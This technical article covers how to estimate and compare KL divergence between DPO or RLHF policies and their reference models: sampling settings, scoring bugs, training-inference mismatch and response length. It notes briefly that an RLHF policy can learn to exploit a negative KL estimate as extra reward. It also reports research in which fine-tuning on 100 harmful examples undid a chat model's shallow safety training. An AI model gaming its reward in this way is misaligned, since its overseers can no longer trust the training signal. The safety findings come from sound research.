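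The argument for estimating KL at deployment settings is that these settings determine what users see. At temperature 1, a long response will probably include some unlikely tokens that a product running at 0.7 would almost never generate. Plotting human ratings against KL also requires measuring both on the same responses. Some RLHF runs use a lower temperature during training too. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, sampled at 0.7 during PPO, so their reward model scored only responses from the policy at that temperature.

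DPO's derivation and loss both use raw probabilities, with no sampling temperature, so the KL in its objective is the KL at temperature 1. A KL measured at another temperature can't be converted to it. In the first example, when both models are rescaled, the KL rises from 0.023 at temperature 1 to 0.14 at temperature 0.25. It then falls toward zero as the temperature approaches 0, because both models give the highest probability to the same token. If their most likely tokens differed, the KL would grow without limit.

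Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Applying either filter to both models makes the KL infinite if the policy can generate a token that the reference's filter excludes.

Temperature 1 is therefore the better default for a DPO model. It is also useful to report the KL at the deployment temperature, provided that the report rescales both models and states T. Rescaling only the policy gives a positive KL even without training. For example, if the reference chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at every step, sampling it at temperature 0.5 gives a KL of 0.057 nats per token from its own unscaled distribution, or about 11 nats over 200 tokens.

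### Top-k, top-p and forced length

Many people filter tokens when sampling but score the responses with raw probabilities. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, for instance, combined a top-p of 0.95 with a temperature of 0.7. To see what a filter does on its own, let S be the set of tokens it allows at some step, and let π_S and ref_S be the two models restricted to S and rescaled to add up to 1. The average log-ratio at that step is

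KL(π_S‖ref_S) + log( π(S)/π_ref(S) )

The first term is never negative, so the average can be negative only if the policy gives the allowed tokens less total probability than the reference does.

Top-p sampling can make the estimate negative when training has flattened the distribution. In an example from the section on exact next-token divergences, the reference gives its top token a probability of 0.95, while the policy gives it 0.90 and doubles the probability of every other token. Sampling from the policy with a top-p of 0.9 then allows only the top token, whose log-ratio is −0.054. Over 200 such steps, the estimate is −10.8 nats, while the true KL is 4.1. If the two models are swapped, so that training has sharpened the distribution, the estimate is 10.8 nats and the true KL is 3.3.

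Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists top-k sampling as a cause of negative KL for this reason. It focuses on RLHF, where a negative KL counts as extra reward and the policy can learn to exploit it. It recommends turning off top-k, setting top-p to 1 and imposing no minimum length.

A minimum length works like a filter that excludes only the end token. Suppose the policy ends its response with probability 0.02 at every step and the reference with probability 0.01, and the models otherwise agree. The true KL is 0.20 nats. Every token other than the end token has a log-ratio of log(0.98/0.99), or about −0.010. If the generator forbids the end token for the first 100 steps, those steps contribute −1.02 nats and the later steps contribute 0.20 on average, so the expected estimate is −0.82 nats.

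The FAQ also names minimum length as a cause of negative values, but the policy it describes gives the end token very low probability and the other tokens very high probability. That would make the log-ratios on the forced tokens positive. For a negative value, the policy must be more likely to stop than the reference.

### Errors in scoring

Even with the right sampling settings, the scoring code can assign the wrong probabilities. Suppose the responses come from π, but the code scores the policy as π' and the reference as ref'. The average is then

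KL(π‖ref') − KL(π‖π')

If only the policy's scores are wrong, the estimate is always too low and can be negative. If only the reference's scores are wrong, the estimate is still a true KL divergence, but measured from the wrong reference, so it can't be negative. These results hold as long as the incorrect scores still form a probability distribution, which they don't when a mask leaves out tokens.

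A simple case is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and stays on unless the model is put in evaluation mode. Huang and colleagues disabled it because it makes log-probabilities irreproducible and the KL penalty unreliable. By the formula above, dropout in the policy lowers the estimate on average. It also changes the estimate each time the same responses are scored.

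### Differences between inference and training software

Using two different programs is a more common source of error. People typically generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with training software such as PyTorch's FSDP. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level GPU routines, the order in which these add numbers, and numerical precision.

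The training and inference programs usually assign nearly the same log-probability to a token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on one sentence that Qwen3-8B generated by greedy decoding. Their log-probabilities are nearly identical at most positions, but at one position they give the highest probability to different tokens. In the paper's training run of a smaller Qwen3 model, the average gap in log-probability stayed small in every batch, while the largest gaps were close to 1 nat for a single token. Changing the batch size alone can alter a result, because the GPU may then divide up its sums differently.

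*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) measured how these gaps add up. When the engine ran small Qwen3 models in FP8, an 8-bit number format, the gap was about 0.02 nats per token and reached 8.9 nats on long responses. That is more than the entire KL of 6.76 nats that Amini and colleagues measured for their DPO model. With BF16, a 16-bit format, the gap was below 0.001 nats per token.

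How much of this gap enters a KL estimate depends on which program scores which model. In the table, the engine generates the responses, and δ is the KL from the engine's version of the policy to the training software's version.

| Policy scored by | Reference scored by | Effect on the estimate | Result if both models have the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | Training software | Small error in either direction | 0 |
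| Engine | Engine | None, for the models as the engine runs them | 0 |
| Engine | Training software | Usually too high | δ |
| Training software | Engine | Too low by δ | −δ |

With the FP8 engine, the last two rows could show about +9 and −9 nats for two identical models. Scoring both models with the same program fixes this. Using the engine only to generate responses is usually safe in BF16. The remaining error is approximately the covariance between the engine's numerical error and the log-ratio, and there is little reason to expect rounding errors to correlate with what DPO changed. Reweighting each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities would correct the next-token distribution but not the distribution of prefixes.

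The gap can also be removed at its source. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), vLLM running on four GPUs and FSDP gave different probabilities throughout an RL run in BF16. The probabilities matched bit for bit once both programs used the same GPU routines. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies BF16 rounding as the root cause and reports that switching to FP16, another 16-bit format, effectively eliminates the mismatch. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers but represents each one more precisely. It rounds a logit between 16 and 32 to the nearest 1/64, compared with the nearest 1/8 in BF16.

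Precision matters even more when summing token log-probabilities over a response. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding a token's log-probability of −0.5 to a running total of −300 therefore leaves the total unchanged, and only more surprising tokens still change it. The scoring code should convert logits to 32-bit numbers before computing log-probabilities and keep the total in that format.

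Rounding can also affect the weights. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), converting to BF16 can erase most of the changes that RL makes to a policy. DPO also tends to make small changes to the weights, so a checkpoint saved in BF16 may not behave exactly like the model in the trainer's memory. The saved checkpoint's KL is usually the one that matters, because people will use that version.

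### Masks, padding and prompts

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* names wrong masking, stale caches and shape mismatches as the hardest bugs to find, because they are silent. For sequence-level KL, the most important mask marks which tokens belong to the response.

Programs process responses in batches and pad the shorter ones. Many people pad with the end token, and Hugging Face's FAQ recommends this for models without a padding token. Huang and colleagues advise against it because a mask that excludes padding during fine-tuning then excludes the real end token too, and the model may never learn to stop. The same mask distorts a KL measurement. In the earlier example, where the policy stops with probability 0.02 and the reference with 0.01, leaving out the end token changes the estimate from 0.20 to −0.50 nats. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the policy writes longer responses, the estimate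 changes from 0.31 to 1.01 nats.

Counting tokens sampled after the end of a response makes the KL estimate too high on average, because the sum then includes next-token KLs for text that isn't part of the response. OpenAI's 2019 code, for example, produced such tokens because it kept sampling to a fixed length even after an end token.

Padding can also shift the position numbers a model uses to locate each token. In the 2023 reproduction, Hugging Face had to supply corrected position numbers when scoring padded prompts, but supplying them during generation made the output collapse. When the code handles padding correctly, little error remains. Huang and colleagues found that padding on the left instead of the right changed the average score of a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by only 0.0005.

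Both models must also receive the same prompt in the same format. Chat models expect a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and a base model used as the reference may have a different template or none. Even a trailing space can matter, and Huang and colleagues omitted it from their prompts because of how tokenizers treat it. If the reference receives a different prompt format, the result is still a true KL, so it is never negative, but it is the KL from a differently prompted model and is often too high. If the reference has a different tokenizer, the same token IDs may stand for different text, and the log-ratios can reach hundreds of nats.

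### Diagnosing a negative or jumping estimate

Sampling noise can explain a slightly negative estimate when the true KL is small. If the estimate is too negative for noise to explain, or jumps between neighboring checkpoints, the following checks should reveal the cause.

1. Score the reference against itself. Load its weights in place of the policy's, leave everything else unchanged, and score a few responses. Every token must have a log-ratio of zero, apart from rounding if two programs do the scoring. An average of zero isn't enough, because positive and negative errors can cancel. A nonzero result points to dropout, precision, the prompt format, the tokenizer or a difference between programs. This test can't detect a wrong sampler or a mask that drops the same tokens for both models, because identical scores give zero on any response.

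2. Score the trained policy twice on the same responses, with different batch sizes and amounts of padding. The totals should agree to within a small fraction of a nat. If they don't, the likely causes are dropout, position numbers or low precision.

3. Print the token IDs and the mask for a few responses. The mask should exclude the prompt, include exactly one end token unless the response hit a length cap, and exclude everything after it.

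4. Test the sampler using the policy alone. At each position, compute the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, which is the expected value of −log π for the next token. Then subtract it from the actual −log π of the sampled token. The differences should average zero. A temperature below 1, top-k and top-p all make the average negative, so the sign is predictable here even though the effect on the KL estimate isn't. In the first two-token example, the difference is −0.037 per token, or −7.5 over a 200-token response, and ten responses are enough to reveal it.

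5. Confirm that the engine generated the responses with the same checkpoint that is being scored. Compare the raw log-probabilities from both programs on the same token IDs. A gap far above the usual one for the number format suggests old weights. In the RL runs of Li and colleagues, an engine that kept its initial weights drifted from the trained model by about 0.7 nats per response with every training step.

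6. Generate a few hundred new responses with the training software. Set the temperature to 1, turn off top-k, top-p and any minimum length, and keep every response, including unfinished ones. It is worth printing the settings actually in force, because Hugging Face found that a model's stored configuration could override the end-token setting passed by the user. If the estimate changes by more than its standard error, the original generation was at fault. If it still jumps, check the histogram of log-ratios for a few extreme responses, which would call for a larger sample.

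## How the number grows with response length

Two groups can sample from the same policy with the same settings and publish very different KL figures if one reports nats per response and the other nats per token. Converting between the two requires the response length, which DPO often increases. Because KL accumulates along a response, a limit on length also changes the per-response total.

### Why a length cap gives a lower bound

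Let K_N be the KL between the two models' distributions over the first N tokens of a response, or over the whole response if it ends sooner. By the chain rule, allowing one more token adds

K_(N+1) − K_N = P(the response has more than N tokens) × (mean next-token KL at position N + 1 in those responses)

where the responses come from the policy. Neither factor can be negative, so K_N never falls as N grows. A measurement that stops every response at N tokens estimates K_N, which is a lower bound on the full KL. This holds only on average. In the two-token example, the response AB has a log-ratio of 0.405 after the first token and −0.288 after the second.

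The KL omitted because of the length cap equals the share of responses that reach the cap multiplied by the average KL they would have added after it. If 2% of responses reach the cap and would have added 30 nats on average, the estimate omits 0.6 nats. If 60% reach it, the estimate omits 18 nats. This share is therefore worth reporting along with the cap.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) allowed responses of up to 512 tokens. One of their two tasks used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. The preferred summaries average 38 tokens, and the DPO models wrote about twice as much, so the limit should rarely have cut them off. The 53-token limit that Song and colleagues used for summarization would cut off many summaries of that length.

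The bound holds only if unfinished responses stay in the sample, with their log-ratios summed over all tokens up to the cap. Discarding them works like the token filters in the previous section, except that it removes whole responses. If the policy finishes within the cap 60% of the time and the reference 95%, the estimate becomes the KL between the two models' finished responses plus log(0.60/0.95), which is −0.46 nats. This estimate can be above or below the full KL.

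A cap on response length can also reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose one policy diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, while another diverges by 20 nats in its first 50 tokens and then matches the reference. The first policy has the smaller KL with a cap of 256 tokens (12.8 versus 20 nats) but the larger KL without one (50 versus 20 nats).

### Steady and front-loaded growth

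If the mean next-token KL is the same at every position, the sequence-level KL is proportional to the mean response length. A rate of 0.1 nats per token gives 10 nats for 100 tokens and 50 nats for 500. One would expect a constant rate if training changed something that affects every sentence, such as tone or vocabulary.

If training mainly changed how responses begin, most of the sequence-level KL accumulates over the early tokens. For example, if the next-token KL starts at 1 nat and falls by 10% with each token, the total reaches 6.5 nats after 10 tokens but never exceeds 10 nats, however long the response is.

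In a refusal, the tokens after the opening probably add little divergence, because even a base model usually continues a refusal once it has begun. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave harmful requests to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. Forcing each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

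### Position-by-position measurements

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on DPO in *Shallow Preference Signals*. On 1,000 instructions, they compared a Llama 3 8B model trained with several rounds of DPO to the fine-tuned model it started from. They estimated the KL at each position by sampling 1,000 next tokens from the DPO model and averaging the log-ratios. The KL was high for the first tokens and much lower for later ones.

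In another experiment, the DPO model wrote the first t tokens and the reference wrote the rest. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of this combination from the reference is K_t, the KL over the first t tokens, because the two don't differ after position t. The combination achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL than blending the two models' probabilities throughout the response, which suggests that early divergence brought more reward per nat than later divergence.

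Later tokens can contribute most of the sequence-level KL even when the next-token KL falls steeply early in the response. If the next-token KL is 0.5 nats for each of the first 10 tokens and 0.02 nats for each of the next 490, the first 10 contribute 5 nats and the rest contribute 9.8.

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the KL between safety-trained chat models and their base versions was also much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones. They measured it along 330 harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. The chat models would rarely write such answers, so the results don't show how the reverse KL grows over the chat models' own responses.

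Another experiment did use the tuned model's own responses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and compared the result with the original chat model. The KL was again largest at the first tokens. After only six gradient steps, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small Qwen3 model with and without a safety prompt. On 500 harmful requests, the divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after position 30. The weights were identical, so this measures the effect of a prompt rather than of training, but it fits the idea that refusing depends on the opening of the response.

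Long reasoning responses have a different pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the trained models' own solutions to competition mathematics problems, divergence was almost zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Average divergence was highest near the start, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end, although individual responses varied widely. Supervised fine-tuning raised divergence throughout the response.

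The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats) at any position, and summing its values over positions doesn't give a KL divergence. Sparse changes can still produce a large total KL in a long response. If 2% of positions have a next-token KL of 0.5 nats and the rest have none, a 10,000-token response has a total KL of 100 nats. The total for one response would rise in steps, but the average over many responses could look nearly linear.

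*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds sparse changes in four pairs of base and tuned models. The tuned models differed from the base models mainly where the base model was uncertain, and there they usually favored the base model's second most likely token. The base models generated the responses in this test, so how often the models differed doesn't show how fast the reverse KL grows.

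### Nats per response or per token

The training objective uses the total KL divergence, and comparisons with best-of-n sampling or with Song and colleagues' upper bound of 2R/β also require it. Padding can lower the per-token rate. If a policy adds 100 tokens of boilerplate to a 100-token response, and both models give those tokens the same probabilities, the total stays the same but the rate halves.

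KL per token is more useful than total KL for comparing tasks with different response lengths. In the two datasets that Park and colleagues used, preferred responses average 37.9 tokens for TL;DR and 79.6 for HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. At 0.1 nats per token, responses of these lengths would have total KLs of 3.8 and 8.0 nats. Length also matters when comparing mathematics with other tasks, as *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) does. In that paper, supervised fine-tuning moved models further from their starting points than reinforcement learning did, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks.

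The KL per token also depends on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more tokens than another, its KL per token is about 17% lower for the same total KL.

"KL per token" can mean two things. Suppose one response has a log-ratio of 5 over 10 tokens and another has a log-ratio of 20 over 100 tokens.

| Convention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per response | (5 + 20)/2 | 12.5 nats |
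| Pooled rate | (5 + 20)/(10 + 100) | 0.227 nats per token |
| Mean of per-response rates | (0.5 + 0.2)/2 | 0.35 nats per token |

Multiplying the pooled rate of 0.227 by the mean length of 55 tokens recovers the total of 12.5 nats. Doing the same with the mean of per-response rates, 0.35, gives 19.25 nats, which is too high. That mean weights all responses equally, so short responses influence it more than they influence the pooled rate. Code that averages over the tokens in each batch and then over batches gives 0.227 if both responses are in one batch and 0.35 if they are in separate batches, so the batch size alone can change the logged KL.

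The safest choice is to report both the mean total and the mean length, so that readers can calculate the pooled rate. With one response per prompt, the standard error of that rate is approximately SD(log-ratio − rate × length) / (√N × mean length), where N is the number of responses.

A similar debate concerns the summed log-ratios in the DPO loss. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that these sums overstate the reward of long chosen responses and understate that of short ones. They object to averaging over tokens because it removes the variation among them. Instead, they randomly select the same number of tokens from each response and sum only those log-ratios. If the two responses in the table were a pair, this would keep 10 tokens from each. The expected sums would be 5 for the short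 response and 2 for the long one, compared with full log-ratios of 5 and 20. The down-sampled sum may be useful in training, but it doesn't estimate the sequence-level KL.

### Splitting a change into length and rate

The total KL equals the pooled rate per token times the mean response length, so doubling the mean length at the same rate doubles the KL. For example, at 0.30 nats per token, lengthening responses from an average of 100 tokens to 160 raises the total from 30 to 48 nats. The total rises by 60% even though the rate per token is unchanged, so the total alone is not enough to tell whether the policy has moved further from the reference at each token.

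The ratio of two models' KLs is the ratio of their KLs per token times the ratio of their mean response lengths. Ahrabian and colleagues published enough data to calculate these ratios for three training methods. Their best DPO model had a KL of 55.0 nats and a mean length of 119.8 tokens. The table gives the differences from DPO for SimPO and for LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response length. The last column is calculated from the other two.

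| Method | Total KL | Mean length | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-DPO | −26.0% | −15.9% | −12.0% |
| SimPO | −20.7% | −22.9% | +2.9% |

SimPO's lower KL is entirely due to shorter responses, while LN-DPO reduced both response length and KL per token. These figures come from the filtered, low-temperature sampling mentioned earlier, so they don't measure the reverse KL at temperature 1. The resulting error may also differ between methods, and SimPO's 2.9% increase in KL per token is so small that it could be noise.

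Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. After two epochs on HH, the penalized model had less than 40% of the standard model's KL and almost half its response length. Its KL per token must therefore have been at least roughly a fifth lower, so shorter responses explain only part of the reduction in KL.

A tendency to write longer responses can add very little KL by itself. In an earlier example, the reference ends its response with probability 0.02 at every step and the policy with probability 0.01. The policy's responses are twice as long on average, 100 tokens instead of 50, yet the KL is only 0.31 nats if the models otherwise agree. Most of the KL that comes with longer responses is due to other differences between the models, which add up over more tokens.

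Splitting the total KL into length and average rate per token can mislead if growth is front-loaded. Suppose the KL of a response is 8 nats from its opening plus 0.02 nats per token. Lengthening responses from 100 to 160 tokens raises the total from 10 to 11.2 nats and lowers the average rate from 0.10 to 0.07 nats per token, although the policy diverges just as much as before at each position. Plotting K_N for both models avoids this problem because it compares them over the same number of tokens.

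### How much of the KL length explains

In March 2024, Park and colleagues tested whether length was a good proxy for KL. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on HH and TL;DR with several values of β and several strengths of the length penalty, then measured each model's KL and mean response length on 256 prompts at temperature 1. The two were only weakly correlated across models. Some models trained with a low β and a length penalty wrote responses as short as those of standard models with β = 0.5, but had significantly higher KL and win rates.

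Length is therefore a poor substitute for measuring KL, but the weak correlation doesn't show that length contributes little to KL in an ordinary DPO run. The length penalty was designed to shorten responses without preventing other changes, so it weakens any link between length and KL. In DPO without the penalty, lowering β lengthened responses and allowed more divergence.

The relationship was stronger among the responses of a single model. In runs with β = 0.1, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the log-ratios of the policy's own responses. In standard DPO, length explained little or none of the variance for responses from the preference dataset, so measuring only those responses would not have revealed the effect.

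In June 2024, Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis to their summarization models of three sizes. For each checkpoint, they sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted

log-ratio = γ · length + error

Length explained much more of the variation for the smallest model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was smaller. A model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget may therefore rely more on simple features such as length.

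The slope γ is another per-token rate. Because the regression has no intercept, long responses influence γ even more than they influence the pooled rate. For the two responses in the earlier example, γ is 0.203 nats per token.

The share of variance explained (R²) doesn't reveal how many nats are due to length. Suppose every token adds r nats on average, with a variance of 2r, and the length is independent of this noise. Then

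R² = r · Var(length) / [ r · Var(length) + 2 · mean length ]

At 0.1 nats per token, R² would be 77% with the lengths of the preferred HH responses but only 20% with those of TL;DR. Growth is perfectly linear in both cases. R² is lower for TL;DR mainly because its lengths vary less, with a standard deviation of 14 tokens compared with 74 for HH.

In this simple model, R² rises with r, so checkpoints with a higher KL should have a higher R². Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests a real change in what drives the log-ratio. As the KL grows, differences unrelated to length, either between prompts or between responses to the same prompt, seem to account for more of its variation.

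Both 2024 studies used responses of at most 512 tokens. *Sparse but Critical* and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* examine reasoning models position by position, but they don't relate each response's total log-ratio to its length. If most of the divergence in a long solution comes from a few decision points, length should predict the total well only when longer solutions contain more of these points.

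## Which reported DPO numbers can be compared

Amini and colleagues measured a KL of 6.76 nats for their DPO model, while Song and colleagues measured 68.95 nats for one of theirs. One model wrote film reviews and the other wrote summaries, and they started from different references, so these values don't show that the second model moved ten times as far. Whether two KL values can be compared depends on how closely the measurements match, but most papers describe theirs only briefly.

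### Published values

Most published values date from 2023 and 2024. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and compares DPO with ε-DPO, a variant that adjusts β separately for each preference pair. The older rows below are a historical record. GPT-2 Large, Pythia and Phi-3 Medium are much less capable than current models, so their KL values are a poor guide to DPO's effect on current models.

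| Study | Model and task | Reference | KL of DPO models | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 Large, film reviews (IMDb) | Fine-tuned on IMDb reviews | Plot only | Per response |
| Song and colleagues, 2024 | Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, summaries (TL;DR) | Fine-tuned on human summaries | 44.90 and 68.95 | Per response |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, 2024 | Phi-3 Medium, safety and helpfulness | Best fine-tuned model from a search | 55.0 | Probably per response |
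| Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, summaries (TL;DR) | Fine-tuned on TL;DR | Plots only | Per response |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma-2-2B, dialogue (HH) | Fine-tuned on chosen responses | Plot only | Not stated |

The next table shows how each group made its measurements.

| Study | Estimator | Prompts | Sampling | Length cap (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Sum of next-token KLs, exact or sampled | Test prompts | Not in main text | Not in main text |
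| Song and colleagues, 2024 | Probably k1 | About 6,450 validation prompts | Temperature not stated | 53 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, 2024 | Summed difference in log-probabilities | HH test prompts | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 256 |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 | Not stated | 256 held-out prompts | Temperature 1 | 512 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | HH test prompts | Temperature 1 | 1,024 |

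In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared several training methods in 22 runs, varying β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL from 3 to 12 nats for PPO. A footnote defines sequence-level KL as "the sum of the per-timestep KL-divergences", which could mean the exact-step estimator or a sum of sampled log-ratios. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the responses were sampled from the policy at temperature 1, because both estimators are then unbiased. At another temperature, they would give different results.

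Song and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the KL across seeds was 1.29 nats for the smaller DPO model and 3.08 for the larger one. Under the normal approximation, sampling one response to each of 6,450 fixed prompts would give the smaller model's KL a standard error of about 0.12 nats. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from training, and sampling more responses would barely reduce it. The paper defines reverse KL as the mean log-ratio, which suggests the k1 estimator, but doesn't report the mean length of the summaries.

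The 55.0 nats reported by Ahrabian and colleagues come from the best DPO run in a search over β, learning rate and number of epochs. They define KL as the summed difference in log-probabilities "over the samples", which most naturally means a sum over each response's tokens, averaged over responses. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 but don't specify whether they also applied it when computing the log-probabilities.

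Rafailov and colleagues (2024) describe their sampler most clearly, and they used the same 256 prompts to measure KL, win rate and length. But they report KL only in plots. Lee and colleagues also report KL only in plots, and they don't state the direction of the KL in their plot of KL against win rate. Another plot in their paper uses the forward KL, so readers can't assume that this one uses the reverse KL.

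*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines sequence-level reverse KL more completely, using a named prompt distribution, a fixed reference, and responses from the policy under evaluation. The paper's training method uses such responses to control its step size. Reproducing a value based on this definition would still require knowing the temperature and length cap.

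### Nats per token do not rank the models

Dividing the published totals by response length seems to put them on a common scale. No summary in the study by Song and colleagues exceeded 53 tokens, so their DPO models diverged by at least 44.90/53 = 0.85 and 68.95/53 = 1.30 nats per token. If the mean length were 40 tokens, the rates would be 1.12 and 1.72. Responses in the study by Ahrabian and colleagues averaged 119.8 tokens, which gives a rate of 55.0/119.8, or about 0.46.

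Phi-3 has a higher total than the smaller Pythia model (55.0 versus 44.90) but only about half its rate. The two models therefore rank in opposite orders by total and by rate, and neither ranking shows which one moved further from its reference.

One reason is that the two averages cover different stretches of text. If divergence is concentrated early in a response, a 53-token average will be higher than a 120-token average for the same model. Suppose every Phi-3 response had 120 tokens and accumulated 45 of its 55 nats in the first 53. Its average over those 53 tokens would be 0.85 nats per token, the same as the smaller Pythia model's lower bound. The remaining 10 nats, spread over 67 tokens, would bring the average for the full response down to 0.46.

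Dividing by length doesn't correct for differences in tokenization or sampling. Pythia and Phi-3 split text into tokens differently, and the Phi-3 figure comes from a low-temperature, filtered sampler, which can raise or lower the estimate.

### Comparisons that hold as published

Two KL values can be compared directly if they share a reference model, a set of prompts, a sampler and a length cap. The estimators can differ as long as both are unbiased. For example, a k1 estimate and an exact-step estimate should agree to within their standard errors. Estimates from k2, or from k3 with a cap on large values, are biased and can't be compared this way.

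A good example is the comparison by Song and colleagues of DPO and HyPO, their version with a KL penalty on fresh samples.

| Model | DPO | HyPO | Difference | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.90 | 27.07 | 17.83 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.95 | 48.98 | 19.97 | 3.0 |

The standard errors are computed from the published standard deviations over three seeds. Both differences are more than six standard errors, so it is safe to conclude that HyPO stayed closer to the reference under this protocol. If the unstated temperature was not 1, the size of the gap might be wrong, but both methods still used the same sampler.

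Comparing the two DPO models in this table takes more care because each KL is measured from a different reference model, one with 1.4B parameters and the other with 2.8B. The larger model has the larger KL from its reference, but two models with equal KLs could still behave very differently.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern with model size, with the smallest Pythia model having the highest KL. Length caps may partly explain the difference. The smallest model's log-ratios depended most on length, and that study's 512-token cap allowed long summaries, whereas a 53-token cap would prevent most of the growth in length. But nobody has isolated the cause, and the groups also used different learning rates and optimizers. Song and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

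Even within a single study, the ranking of methods by KL can depend on which runs are compared. In the study by Ahrabian and colleagues, DPO's best run had a higher KL than the best runs of SimPO and LN-DPO, but DPO had the lower KL among the best 10% of settings. They attribute this to the many DPO runs that learned little beyond the fine-tuned reference. A low average KL can therefore reflect runs that barely trained, so a fair comparison should show KL alongside quality.

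### Comparisons that need a conversion

Some mismatches are easy to fix if the authors have kept the right data.

| What differs | Conversion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Total or pooled rate | Multiply the rate by mean length | Mean length in tokens |
| Bits or nats | Multiply bits by 0.693 | Nothing else |
| KL penalty or KL | Divide the penalty by β | β |
| Length cap | Sum only the tokens up to the shorter cap | Log-ratio of each token |
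| Prompts | Average over the prompts both studies used | KL for each prompt |
| Reference | Score the responses with the other reference | Responses and reference weights |

The length conversion works from longer responses to shorter ones, but not the reverse. Cutting 512-token responses at token 53 gives exactly the responses that a 53-token cap would have produced, provided the sampler is otherwise the same, but a 53-token response doesn't show how the policy would have continued.

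Song and colleagues computed the 68.95 nats on their whole validation set after one epoch. In a separate experiment, they trained DPO and HyPO models of the same size for five epochs and plotted KL on the first 300 validation examples. DPO drifted further from the reference than HyPO over the five epochs. Measuring how much KL the extra epochs added requires recomputing the one-epoch value on the same 300 examples, though the correction is probably small. If KL had a standard deviation of 20 nats across prompts, the average over 300 randomly chosen prompts would typically differ from the full average by about 1.2 nats.

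Changing the reference requires another pass through a model. For responses sampled from π and two references, ref1 and ref2,

KL(π‖ref1) = KL(π‖ref2) + E_π[log ref2 − log ref1]

The last term is an average over the policy's responses and can be negative, so the KL between the two references can't replace it.

The choice of reference model matters when training has several stages. The method of Chen and colleagues can refine a model that another method has already aligned, so the reference could be the model before or after the earlier alignment. The KLs of successive stages don't add up to the KL of the whole process. For example, if three normal distributions have standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, each step has a KL of 0.5 nats, but the KL between the first and last is 2 nats. If the second step had returned to a mean of 0, the KL between the first and last would be zero.

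### Comparisons that do not hold

A KL estimated from stored responses shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as one estimated from sampled responses. Rafailov et al. (2024) plot win rates against the square root of each estimate for the same DPO models. A horizontal-axis value of 5 means a reverse KL of 25 nats in one set of plots and an approximate forward KL of 25 nats in the other. The dataset-based curves for TDPO and AlphaDPO can't be combined with sampled KLs either.

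KL values measured with different samplers also can't be soundly compared. The Phi-3 model's 55.0 nats fall between the two Pythia values, but the three can't be ranked because the Phi-3 value comes from filtered sampling at temperature 0.7. No formula converts it to temperature 1, so a comparison would require sampling new responses.

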